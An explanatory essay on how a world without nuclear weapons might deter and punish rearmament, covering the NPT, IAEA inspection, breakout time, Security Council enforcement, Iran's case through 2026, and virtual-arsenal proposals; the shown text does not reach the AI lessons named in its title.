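# Preventing Nuclear Rearmament After Abolition: The Debate Since 2007 and Its Lessons for AI Restraint

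## What would remain after the last nuclear weapon was destroyed

Nuclear zero is a condition in which no state has an assembled nuclear weapon and a treaty forbids all states from having one. Shortly after the Second World War, the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered in the Baruch Plan to give up its few weapons if an international body took control of all nuclear activity, but the plan failed. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev briefly revived the idea of abolition at their 1986 Reykjavik summit, but governments otherwise largely left the subject alone until after the Cold War. Strategists did not seriously take up the narrower question of what would keep a state from rebuilding its weapons after such a treaty until after January 2007.

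In January 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* published a call for a world without nuclear weapons by former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former secretary of defense William Perry, and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007) granted that deterrence, the prevention of attack by the threat of retaliation, had been essential to security in the Cold War, but argued that it was becoming more dangerous and less effective. North Korea had just tested a bomb and Iran was enriching uranium. The four warned that new nuclear states lacked the precautions against accident and unauthorised launch that Washington and Moscow had built over decades, and that threats of retaliation could not deter terrorists. They proposed eight steps, among them slower launch procedures for deployed weapons,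 large cuts in every arsenal, ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests and a worldwide halt to the production of bomb material.

Campaigners had asked for most of this before. Krieger (2007), himself a campaigner, wrote in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world* that the article was amazing less for its proposals than for its signatories. The Global Security Institute welcomed it in its *GSI eNewsletter* (2007) as an endorsement of work that disarmament groups had been doing for years. In Perkovich and Acton's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a volume of debate on how abolition could work, the British strategist Lawrence Freedman explained why the signatures mattered. During the Cold War, mass movements such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and scientists' groups such as Pugwash pressed for disarmament, and policy elites routinely opposed it. Officials preferred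 to manage the balance of terror, which they called "arms control" to distinguish it from disarmament. After 2007 elder statesmen led the cause, and the debate shifted towards how to reach zero and stay there in practice.

A year later Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2008), in *Toward a Nuclear-Free World*, warned that the spread of weapons, knowledge and material had brought the world to a tipping point. They recorded that Gorbachev and the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, had both backed the call for abolition. Barack Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague in April 2009. Shultz and colleagues kept writing for the newspaper, and titled their January 2010 article *How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent*. The title is consistent with their support for abolition, which they had always described as a joint enterprise of the armed states and never as something for America to do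 alone.

The 2007 article contains little about what would follow abolition. Two of its eight steps, controlling uranium enrichment and halting production of bomb material, would make rearmament harder. In one other sentence, the four called for effective measures against threatening nuclear activity, but they left others to work out what those might be.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the nine armed states

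Any move to zero would start from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had built and tested a nuclear explosive before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone else. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* counts 186 other parties. These states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of their nuclear material, while the treaty protects their access to civil nuclear technology. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

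How much Article VI requires has long been disputed. Shultz and his co-authors read the treaty as an agreement by the five nuclear-weapon states to divest themselves of their weapons over time. Freedman thought it had never required more than best efforts, and that the unarmed states were angry because the armed ones treated even that requirement with disdain. A party may also leave the treaty, though only North Korea has done so, announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

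The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states' accounts of their nuclear material and visits sites to confirm that none has gone to weapons. In the early 1990s, Iraq and North Korea were found to have undeclared nuclear material and activities. In 1997 the agency drew up an Additional Protocol with wider reporting and access, but the NPT does not oblige any state to sign it. The recognised nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors only by voluntary agreement. Of the 717 nuclear facilities under safeguards worldwide, the International Panel on Fissile Materials counted 11 covered by these agreements. A treaty on nuclear zero would therefore send large numbers of inspectors to the countries where they have done the least work.

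Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five recognised by the NPT; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it; and North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimated that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with aircraft. The total peaked above 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026).

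The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States, which own almost 86 per cent of them, are dismantling warheads they had already retired (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, and in May the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed outcome document for the third time in a row.

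### What a weapon needs, and which parts outlast it

Suppose nuclear weapons have been abolished, and an invented country, Varland, has dismantled its last two hundred warheads under the treaty. It still runs a dozen power reactors, a plant that enriches uranium for them and another that reprocesses their spent fuel. Its air force and missile troops keep their conventional duties. The people who designed and built its warheads have moved to civil research or retired.

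To build a usable weapon again, Varland would need fissile material, a design, skilled makers and a vehicle to carry the weapon to its target. Fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. It does not occur in nature in usable form, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials calls the difficulty of producing it the main technical barrier to the bomb. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki would take only 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, allowing for losses in production. The United States has disclosed that 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a more modern design.

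Making a uranium bomb requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235; nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Operators draw off a stream slightly richer in the lighter atoms and repeat the process through many machines. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched and directly usable in weapons, and weapon builders prefer 90 per cent or more. Varland's centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material, because bomb material only requires operators to carry the same process further.

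Plutonium forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. In reprocessing, engineers dissolve the spent fuel behind heavy shielding and separate the plutonium chemically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* rates this as easier than enrichment because it separates different elements rather than two forms of the same one, and detailed descriptions of the standard method have been in print since the 1950s and 1960s. Varland reprocesses to reuse the plutonium as fuel. The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that even unsophisticated builders could make a weapon from power-reactor plutonium, though it is less convenient than plutonium made for weapons and many in the nuclear industry once believed it useless for them.

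Neither plant is evidence of a plan to build bombs, and inspectors who visit Varland will find lawful equipment being used lawfully. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes every step of this fuel cycle as peaceful in itself, but it singles out enrichment and reprocessing because a country that masters either could later make weapon material.

Material from the old warheads would also remain. Dismantling a warhead separates its parts, but the metal in the core remains as explosive as before until someone dilutes it, burns it in a reactor or buries it. By 2021 about 680 tonnes of highly enriched uranium had been eliminated, most of it through American and Russian programmes that diluted it to make reactor fuel. Plutonium has proved much harder to dispose of. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that in 2025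 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and Russia formally left the agreement under which both countries were to dispose of theirs. Most of the American surplus is still in weapon components. France has said it will make new warheads as necessary from material released by its reductions of the 1990s.

At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The plutonium alone would make some 71,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each. Roughly three-quarters of it lies outside weapons and the stocks available for them, but civil plutonium could also be used to make bombs. Japan, which has never had a nuclear weapon, owns 44.4 tonnes, enough for more than 5,000 at the same 8 kilograms each. Even South Africa, the only state to have eliminated an arsenal it built itself, kept several hundred kilograms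 of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in 2022 that this stock was shrinking but still existed.

Designs would survive too. No inspector could prove that Varland had kept no copies, and the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold weapon designs whose spread nobody has been able to trace in full. The simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, is easy enough to build that states have stockpiled it without a nuclear test. Skill is easier to lose, because some of it is held only by machinists and engineers who learned on the job, and it fades as they die unless the state trains successors. Varland would have the least difficulty with delivery vehicles, because many missiles and aircraft can carry both nuclear and conventional warheads. Russia has fired conventionally armed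 Oreshnik missiles, which can also carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine. A ban on nuclear warheads would not by itself remove such systems.

### Words for what Varland might do next

Varland's reactors, plants and trained people give it a latent capacity, which is the ability to make nuclear weapons that comes with a civil nuclear industry, whether or not anyone intends to use it. People, plants, materials or designs are a hedge if the government keeps them so that it can reverse its disarmament. The same enrichment plant can be part of either, depending on why the state keeps it, and inspectors cannot determine that reason by counting centrifuges.

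Breakout is a state's open or secret attempt to acquire nuclear weapons, either in breach of the ban or after leaving it. Varland might secretly divert uranium, or it might announce its withdrawal, expel the inspectors and build weapons openly. Because Varland once had an arsenal, its rebuilding would also count as reconstitution, a term that does not apply to a country building its first bomb.

Breakout time runs from the decision to build until the first usable weapon. Many published figures count only the time to produce enough fissile material, which is shorter. Warning time is the part of breakout time left after others detect the attempt. If Varland needs six months and its neighbours find out after four, they have two months to negotiate, impose sanctions, attack the plants or start building weapons of their own.

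Perkovich and Acton report that the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material in about the time a state would need to turn it into a weapon. The agency puts that time at a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a year for low-enriched uranium, but Perkovich and Acton suspect that a state could work faster in both cases. If the agency took all the time its goal allows, its warning would come at about the time the first bomb was ready, leaving little time to respond.

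### The debate of 2008 and 2009

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the physicist James Acton were the first after the 2007 article to work through these problems at length. In their study, published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies as an Adelphi Paper in September 2008, they took the duty to disarm as given and asked how states could carry it out safely. The chapters cover politics, verification, the nuclear industry, enforcement and hedging. Governments had done little of this work. They noted that no nuclear-weapon state had even one employee working full time to find out what it would take to decommission all its weapons verifiably.

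Perkovich and Acton dealt early with the oldest objection, that nobody can disinvent nuclear weapons. They answered that this is true of every human creation, including the gas chamber and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and that societies have still banned and dismantled things they found intolerable. They argued that what matters is whether states could verify the dismantling everywhere and keep the risk of cheating low. This answers the slogan, but it doesn't address the plants and plutonium Varland would still have. Perkovich and Acton conceded in their last chapter that a state that had demolished its weapons complex and placed all its material under inspection would still be far better able to build a bomb than a state that had never made one, so some hedging was inevitable.

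Carnegie then invited critics from thirteen countries to criticize the paper, and published it with seventeen replies in February 2009. The critics included Frank Miller, who had spent decades in American nuclear policy, the Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang, the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo and Ian Hore-Lacy, who spoke for the nuclear industry. In a closing essay, Perkovich and Acton concentrated on where the critics disagreed with one another and did not defend their own text. One disagreement is central to Varland's case. Perkovich and Acton thought that former nuclear powers could rebuild a small number of weapons fairly quickly. Freedman expected a successful reconstruction to take a long time and to bring severe penalties if discovered, and he worried more about the last stages before zero than about zero itself.

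This literature contains four positions. Supporters of an enforced zero want the major powers to jointly inspect every state and punish any violator, by force if necessary. Jonathan Schell, an American writer on nuclear arms, proposed in 1984 that states give up the weapons but openly keep the means to rebuild them within weeks (a "virtual arsenal"), so that a cheat would soon face armed opponents. Pan and others would outlaw the weapons first and work out the details of elimination afterwards. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, broadly follows this order. Miller would keep nuclear deterrence because he thinks that it has restrained the great powers since 1945 and that abolitionists have yet to explain what would replace it.

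## The case for zero enforced by the major powers

Supporters of an enforced zero argue that even perfect inspectors could only report a violation, not end it. A government will therefore give up its last nuclear weapon only if it trusts other states to stop a violator. Perkovich and Acton thought that this trust would have to be exceptionally strong, and found it curious that earlier plans for abolition offered so little on the subject. The Canberra Commission, an expert panel that the Australian government set up in 1995, wrote 120 pages on how to reach zero. It agreed that states must be sure of a response to any violation, but left the Security Council to continue considering what that response should be.

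Patricia Lewis, a physicist who specialises in verification, replied that inspection has historically worked much better than enforcement. Perkovich and Acton reasoned in the Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010) that, if she is right, the difficulties of verification do not rule out abolition, and enforcement is the main obstacle. Yet governments with nuclear weapons commission studies of verification and resist assigning officials to the politics of enforcement. Perkovich and Acton guessed that this is because modern states are more comfortable with technical problems, even when the main difficulty is political.

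### Choosing a punishment and ordering it in time

Most writers on enforcement ask which punishments would deter a violator or deny it any gain, and their answers are similar. The enforcers would demand an explanation, then suspend nuclear trade, isolate the violator diplomatically, cut off arms sales and impose increasingly severe economic sanctions. Some analysts would also expel the state from every international organisation. As a last resort, the enforcers would bomb its plants or remove its government. Perkovich and Acton accepted this list but thought it left out half the problem, because an institution also has to decide that a violation has occurred and order the punishment, fast enough to matter and with enough legitimacy for other states to go along. Earlier authors had mostly assumed this would happen.

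Good inspection makes the decision harder in one respect, because the earlier inspectors catch a violation, the less evidence there is of a bomb. If they found an undeclared centrifuge hall in Varland but no highly enriched uranium, the government could say the hall was a fuel plant that officials had forgotten to declare. It could even admit to weapons work but insist that it had never meant to finish a bomb and had only wanted to warn off a hostile neighbour and make other states step in. Or the inspectors might find polonium-210, which can help start a bomb's chain reaction, but no sign that Varland was making material for a core.

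Bruce Larkin, who compiled an encyclopedia of disarmament problems, listed grounds on which enforcers might disagree in such a case, and Perkovich and Acton added another. Governments could dispute whether Varland's centrifuge hall was part of a breakout attempt, whether the offence was serious enough to punish, and how soon a bomb could follow. They could doubt that sanctions or air strikes would work. Some might value Varland's trade or friendship more than the ban, and others might suspect the leading enforcers of using the case to increase their own power. Governments could hold any of these views in good faith and still delay enforcement.

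Perkovich and Acton thought ambiguous cases of this kind were the most likely violations. They thought it less likely that a medium-sized power would openly break the ban to keep a larger one from intervening on its territory, and least likely that a renegade leader would reveal a secret arsenal and attack. In an ambiguous case, each enforcer's response would depend heavily on its relations with the suspect. China would probably want a harsher response than the United States to suspicious activity in Japan, and the United States would probably be more lenient than Russia or France if Israel were the suspect.

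One remedy is to narrow what the treaty allows, which leaves less to argue about. The idea dates from 1946, when the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American study behind the Baruch Plan, proposed leaving national governments very little nuclear activity of their own. If a treaty banned all national enrichment, Varland's hall would be a violation whatever its purpose. The enforcers could still disagree about what to do, but not about whether the hall was legal.

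### Who would give the order

The UN Security Council is the obvious enforcer, since it can already impose sanctions and authorise war. Its five permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT, and each can veto any decision. Any rival body would need the acceptance of all five, so Perkovich and Acton found it hard to imagine one that the five did not want. But the veto prevents the Council from acting against a permanent member or a state that a permanent member protects. In the mid-1990s its members disagreed about how strictly to enforce Iraq's disarmament, and China and Russia were later slower than the United States to punish Iran and North Korea. The United States was also inconsistent. George W. Bush called proliferation the greatest threat to the country in 2004, but in 2005 he agreed to nuclear cooperation with India, which had never joined the NPT, because he judged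 the partnership to be worth the damage to the treaty.

Ernesto Zedillo thought that the five permanent members of the Security Council would have to give up the veto along with their weapons, and that abolition would fail without veto reform. He saw no reason why adding members alone would make the Council work better, because its effectiveness depends more on its voting rules than on its size. Perkovich and Acton found his analysis persuasive but expected at least one of the five to refuse.

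India has campaigned for decades both for disarmament and for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. If the Council were to enforce a nuclear ban, Perkovich and Acton expected India to ask for a veto in return for giving up its arsenal, because no Indian party could easily accept that China had a veto over enforcement and India did not. Pakistan would then oppose India's promotion or demand the same for itself. The Indian general V. R. Raghavan doubted that his country would want to join a coalition of enforcers at all, and wanted enforcement to be subject to the will of all UN members. Perkovich and Acton asked how India could hold a permanent seat and stay out of enforcement, and how a body answerable to every state could act reliably and on time.

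Israel knows that most states would refuse it a seat on the Council, so it would ask for something else. A few warheads could destroy Israel, so it might not survive a violation that the United States could. Perkovich and Acton thought that Israel would keep its weapons until its neighbours had become far less threatening, its intelligence services could give it enough warning to win a race to rearm, and the Council had shown that it would enforce resolutions that bear on Israel's security. A treaty could promise this, but Israel would want to see it done before it disarmed.

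To keep the ban clear of these quarrels, its drafters could create a separate body with no vetoes and let the five permanent members keep their veto on everything else. But nuclear violations seldom occur in isolation from other security disputes. If Varland were massing troops on the border of a neighbour accused of hiding plutonium, the new body might order sanctions on the neighbour while the Council was trying to protect it, and no higher authority could decide which order prevailed. The physicist Zia Mian suggested that the International Court of Justice could settle disputes over compliance. A court might well be more impartial than the Council, but Perkovich and Acton doubted that it would be quick or effective enough.

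Automatic penalties would remove the need for a vote. The treaty would specify in advance what evidence triggers them, and once inspectors had established that evidence, every state would have to freeze investment in the violator or stop trading with it. Perkovich and Acton expected governments to resist. Politicians would warn that inspectors might wrongly accuse their own country, or that it would be punished for responding to another state's cheating. Trading partners of a powerful violator would fear its retaliation, even if they could say the treaty gave them no choice. But a government that rejected automatic penalties would also face trouble at home, because its opponents could argue that the ban was too weak to justify giving up the deterrent. Perkovich and Acton still concluded that the stronger states would probably insist on deciding case by case.

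The American analyst Roger Speed proposed in 1994 to give the enforcers nuclear weapons. In his first stage, states would keep small arsenals but could use them only if a majority of the Security Council agreed and no permanent member objected. Later they would hand over what remained to an international force, which would answer to the Council and exist only to deter, or possibly retaliate against, an outlaw with hidden or newly built bombs. The permanent members would give up the veto for that purpose alone. The plan fits the definition of nuclear zero, because no state would own a nuclear weapon. But every disarming state would want an equal say over the force. Many non-nuclear states might fear that an international body would use the weapons, while others might think it too unlikely to use them to deter anyone. Perkovich and Acton mainly objected that governments would hand over their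 arsenals only if they trusted one another almost completely, and in that case they would hardly need the force.

If all these arrangements failed, strong states might act alone or in small coalitions. Perkovich and Acton expected this to remain possible under any treaty, and it is the fastest form of enforcement because nobody else has to be persuaded. But it conflicts with their proposal that the United States reassure Russia and China by renouncing unilateral and small-coalition interventions. If the United States kept that promise, it could not intervene when the Council was deadlocked, and breaking it would confirm Russian and Chinese fears. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais asked how large a coalition would have to be to count as legitimate, and doubted that Moscow or Beijing would accept the support of most states in the region as enough.

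### Leaving the treaty

A violator could also try to escape punishment by leaving the treaty. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, when the IAEA was demanding to inspect two suspect sites, and suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. The Security Council did not punish the withdrawal, and imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

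Perkovich and Acton called this a dishonourable withdrawal, because North Korea left after inspectors had already found it in breach. They used the same term for a state that acquires nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, then leaves and uses it to make weapons. A treaty on nuclear zero could provide no right to withdraw, like the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. The case for denying that right would be stronger than under the NPT, because a state that left a universal ban would not face the five nuclear powers that can counterbalance a state leaving the NPT. But every recent arms control agreement has allowed withdrawal, and a government that doubted the Council's protection would want that option.

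Perkovich and Acton therefore preferred to restrict withdrawal. The treaty would list the permitted grounds, require long consultations, and bar a state in breach from leaving. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, had suggested that any state wishing to quit the NPT should first submit to inspections as intrusive as those in Iraq in late 2002, to show that it had not already started a weapons programme. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wanted supplied equipment and material to stay under inspection even after the buyer had withdrawn. Such clauses could not hold a determined government in the treaty, but they would remove some of the ambiguity that Larkin described. A state that expelled its inspectors while under investigation would plainly be breaking the rules, so the enforcers would have less to dispute.

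### Iran as a test

Iran has been the longest test of the existing arrangements. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which suspended enrichment for part of that time. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant was revealed. Most of Larkin's disagreements came up in those years, including whether Iran wanted a bomb and whether sanctions would do more harm than good.

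In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran accepted tight limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The deal also ensured that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. No other arrangement in the record comes so close to automatic enforcement. But the United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran then exceeded them step by step until it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

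The board again found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month and has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and killed its supreme leader. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were hit in this war too.

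A coalition of two thus did by force in days what the Council had not managed in two decades, but the inspectors could no longer account for the material. The agency's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have been unable to do so since June 2025. The agency also does not know exactly where another enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it holds any nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. Iran says that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in November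 2026 the four Western powers on the board told Iran that no technical reason prevented the inspectors' return, and accused it of stonewalling.

The 2015 Iran deal's mechanism for restoring sanctions worked as designed, at least on paper. Britain, France and Germany triggered it, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September 2025 despite Russian and Chinese objections. A panel of experts was supposed to monitor them, but the Security Council never approved its members. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that when the panel's mandate ran out in September 2026, eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. A Russian veto had ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in 2024. Russia denies that the Iran sanctions are legal. According to Anadolu's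 *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia's delegation argued that the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired in October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the matter.

A veto can still block the enforcement of automatic penalties. The negotiators of 2015 kept the veto out of the decision to punish, but Russia and China vetoed the means of carrying out the punishment. France is now considering a monitoring team run by the Western powers, which would again leave enforcement to a coalition.

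On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, because Iran had failed to cooperate with an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry blames the supposed breach on the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). By late November, members of Iran's parliament had drafted several bills to leave the NPT and were waiting for the leadership to decide (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). If Iran left now, it would leave while in breach, as North Korea did.

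Supporters of an enforced zero can point out that Iran is not known to have built a bomb in the 24 years since Natanz was exposed, and that pressure of several kinds may have contributed to that. They can also object that Iran has tested a divided Council in an unequal nuclear order, whereas no state would agree to zero until the great powers had reconciled their interests. The second reply is fair, but Perkovich and Acton wrote that, in the meantime, enforcing the existing non-proliferation rules would give the permanent members ample opportunity to show whether they could make the Council work, and that the move towards zero would stop if they failed. By that standard the members are failing, and Israel in particular has little reason to entrust its safety to them.

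### A concert of powers

Harald Müller, the director of a German research institute, thought that good relations between the great powers had to come before any of these arrangements. In his reply to Perkovich and Acton, he argued that states would make progress towards zero only if the nuclear-armed powers grew confident that none of them meant the others harm, and if they stayed united against any state that broke the rules, even taking joint military action in extreme cases. Rivals would meet neither condition. They would see a would-be proliferator as a possible ally against each other and treat an attempt to discipline it as a grab for influence.

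Müller's model was the Concert of Europe, the conferences and consultations that kept peace between Europe's great powers for more than a generation after the Napoleonic wars. In a modern version, the members would treat one another as equals, give up strategies built on military superiority, and respect each other's vital interests, including a secure neighbourhood. They would consult permanently, and more intensively as a crisis approached. None would use force unilaterally or seek a private advantage from the crisis. Müller added a rule, absent from the old concert, that members must respect the integrity of smaller states that obey international law, because otherwise those states would want nuclear weapons.

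The members of the nineteenth-century concert ranged from fairly liberal Britain to autocratic Russia, so Müller did not think that a concert required similar governments. Its members would have to respect each other's sensitivities, however, and he was willing to accept weaker verification for that reason. Perkovich and Acton had suggested a recognised role for private citizens and organisations in reporting violations. Müller opposed any formal system for this because he thought China and Russia would never accept it. Perkovich and Acton still liked the idea of a concert, and wrote in *What's Next?* that it deserved much more attention, partly because it shows that abolition does not require a world government.

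A concert of major powers requires most of the trust that enforcement is meant to supply. Müller responded to this problem by arguing that disarmament changes the conditions under which states take each later step. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1986 to admit foreign observers to its military exercises, no expert predicted that the process would end in German unification. He therefore proposed standing groups of experts on verification and enforcement, who would keep revising their plans as relations improved, and advised against fixing the details of the last stage in advance.

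Relations among the major powers have since moved further from such a concert. Müller suggested building it from the G8, a group of leading industrial states that then included Russia, by adding China and India. He already saw Russia's 2008 war with Georgia as proof that a concert was far off. The other members suspended Russia from the G8 in 2014, when it annexed Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. That war also exposed a conflict between two of his rules, because what Moscow calls a secure neighbourhood is incompatible with Ukraine's territorial integrity.

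### Who would confront a newly armed state

Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst who later oversaw nuclear policy at the Pentagon under Obama, granted for the sake of argument that a concert might form and that other states might accept its authority. He asked how its members would act as "global sheriffs" against a state that brandished new bombs and set out to conquer or coerce its neighbours. He also asked whether their publics would support a war against a nuclear-armed enemy when their own countries had no nuclear weapons, and whether conventional forces could win quickly enough to save the millions who might die in a longer war. He complained that Perkovich and Acton had given this case little more than a paragraph.

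Perkovich and Acton argue that a violator caught early would have only a few weapons. In their view, other states would unite against it, use air power and missile defences to blunt its threats, and rebuild weapons of their own if they had to. Perkovich and Acton also read history as showing that nuclear weapons protect their owner from attack but don't help it to seize and hold territory. The war in Ukraine has weakened the claim about territory. Russia has held a large part of the country for years, and fear of nuclear escalation is one reason NATO's members have armed Ukraine but not fought for it. The comparison is imperfect because Russia has thousands of warheads and a violator would have a handful. But NATO has nuclear-armed members, and Roberts was asking about enforcers who would have no nuclear weapons.

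Roberts also saw little encouragement in the record of collective security, which states have been trying to build for about a century. The Security Council did not prevent or reverse the nuclear programmes of India, Pakistan or North Korea, and its members fell out in public over Iraq. Roberts still thought the political conditions for abolition were worth working towards, though remote, and wanted the United States to keep an effective deterrent in the meantime.

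### When the violator is a great power

Jonathan Schell and Pan Zhenqiang complained that Perkovich and Acton had paid too little attention to a violation by the United States or Russia. Perkovich and Acton accepted the criticism in the Carnegie Endowment essay. Few states would dare to impose sanctions on a great power, and fewer still would attack one. The strongest states would have the least need to cheat, because their conventional forces could protect them, but Perkovich and Acton thought this would hold only while each was satisfied with the conventional balance. They also recalled that the United States had withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and that Russia had failed to eliminate all its biological weapons as a treaty required, but neither country suffered any serious penalty.

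The Council therefore probably could not enforce a ban on the United States, Russia or China in the way it has tried to enforce limits on Iran. Changing the voting rules would not help, since other states would still have to carry out the decision against a country able to hurt them badly in return. A great power might still keep to the ban because it expected that its rivals would rearm if it cheated, leaving it no safer than before. But this would restrain it only if the rivals could rebuild their weapons before it could exploit its lead.

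## The case for zero with a permitted ability to rebuild

Other states may be unable to punish a great power that breaks a nuclear ban, but its rivals can rearm. Some writers would make the threat of rearmament the main safeguard of nuclear zero, and would let states openly keep the means to rebuild their arsenals. This would depend much less on the Security Council than an enforced zero does, because each state could restore the balance by itself.

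### Spreading the dangerous plants

The idea is almost as old as the bomb. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, American officials and their advisers proposed that an international authority own and run every plant that could produce bomb material. The advisers accepted that no international guard could hold a plant against the army of the country where it stood. They also recognised that as long as all the plants were in the United States, other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own.

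The advisers therefore wanted the authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations. A government that seized those on its own soil would gain little, because others could seize theirs. The seizure would also clearly warn other countries, and the advisers reckoned that the culprit would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Strategic balance would take priority over local demand for electricity in choosing where to put the plants. The changeover would take years, and the United States would still have plants at home during that time. The advisers noted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that this would leave the country well placed if the plan collapsed.

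### From Schell to Mazarr

Jonathan Schell applied the same reasoning to plants that the states themselves would run. His 1982 book *The Fate of the Earth* described what a nuclear war would do, and critics complained that it offered no way to get rid of the weapons. The historian Martin Sherwin, interviewed in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*, presents *The Abolition* (1984) as Schell's answer to them. Sherwin also thinks Schell's ideas were the basis for the later appeals by Shultz, Kissinger, Perry and Nunn.

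Schell thought that earlier plans had failed because they required a world government, which hardly anyone wanted. He proposed relying on deterrence instead, and argued that it would survive abolition because people would still know how to make the weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) quotes Schell's summary: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." His proposed treaty would let former nuclear powers keep fissile material, trained workers and production plants at an agreed readiness. Schell also thought missile defences would be useful, because they could be large, tested and openly deployed, while a cheat's force would be small and untested.

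In 1997 the American analyst Michael Mazarr edited a book on what he called virtual nuclear arsenals. Under this plan, states would take their weapons apart and store the components, but could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. The components include warheads removed from missiles, so the plan reaches zero only if states dismantle the warheads too.

Ford, a former American official, called the idea "countervailing reconstitution". Speaking for the Bush administration in 2007, he said it might have to be part of deterring breakout from a world without nuclear weapons. American governments have used similar reasoning to justify smaller arsenals. The Obama administration, for example, expected to give up more of its spare warheads once it had modernised the plants that could build replacements. But the United States still had thousands of warheads, so this does not show whether the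 reasoning holds at zero.

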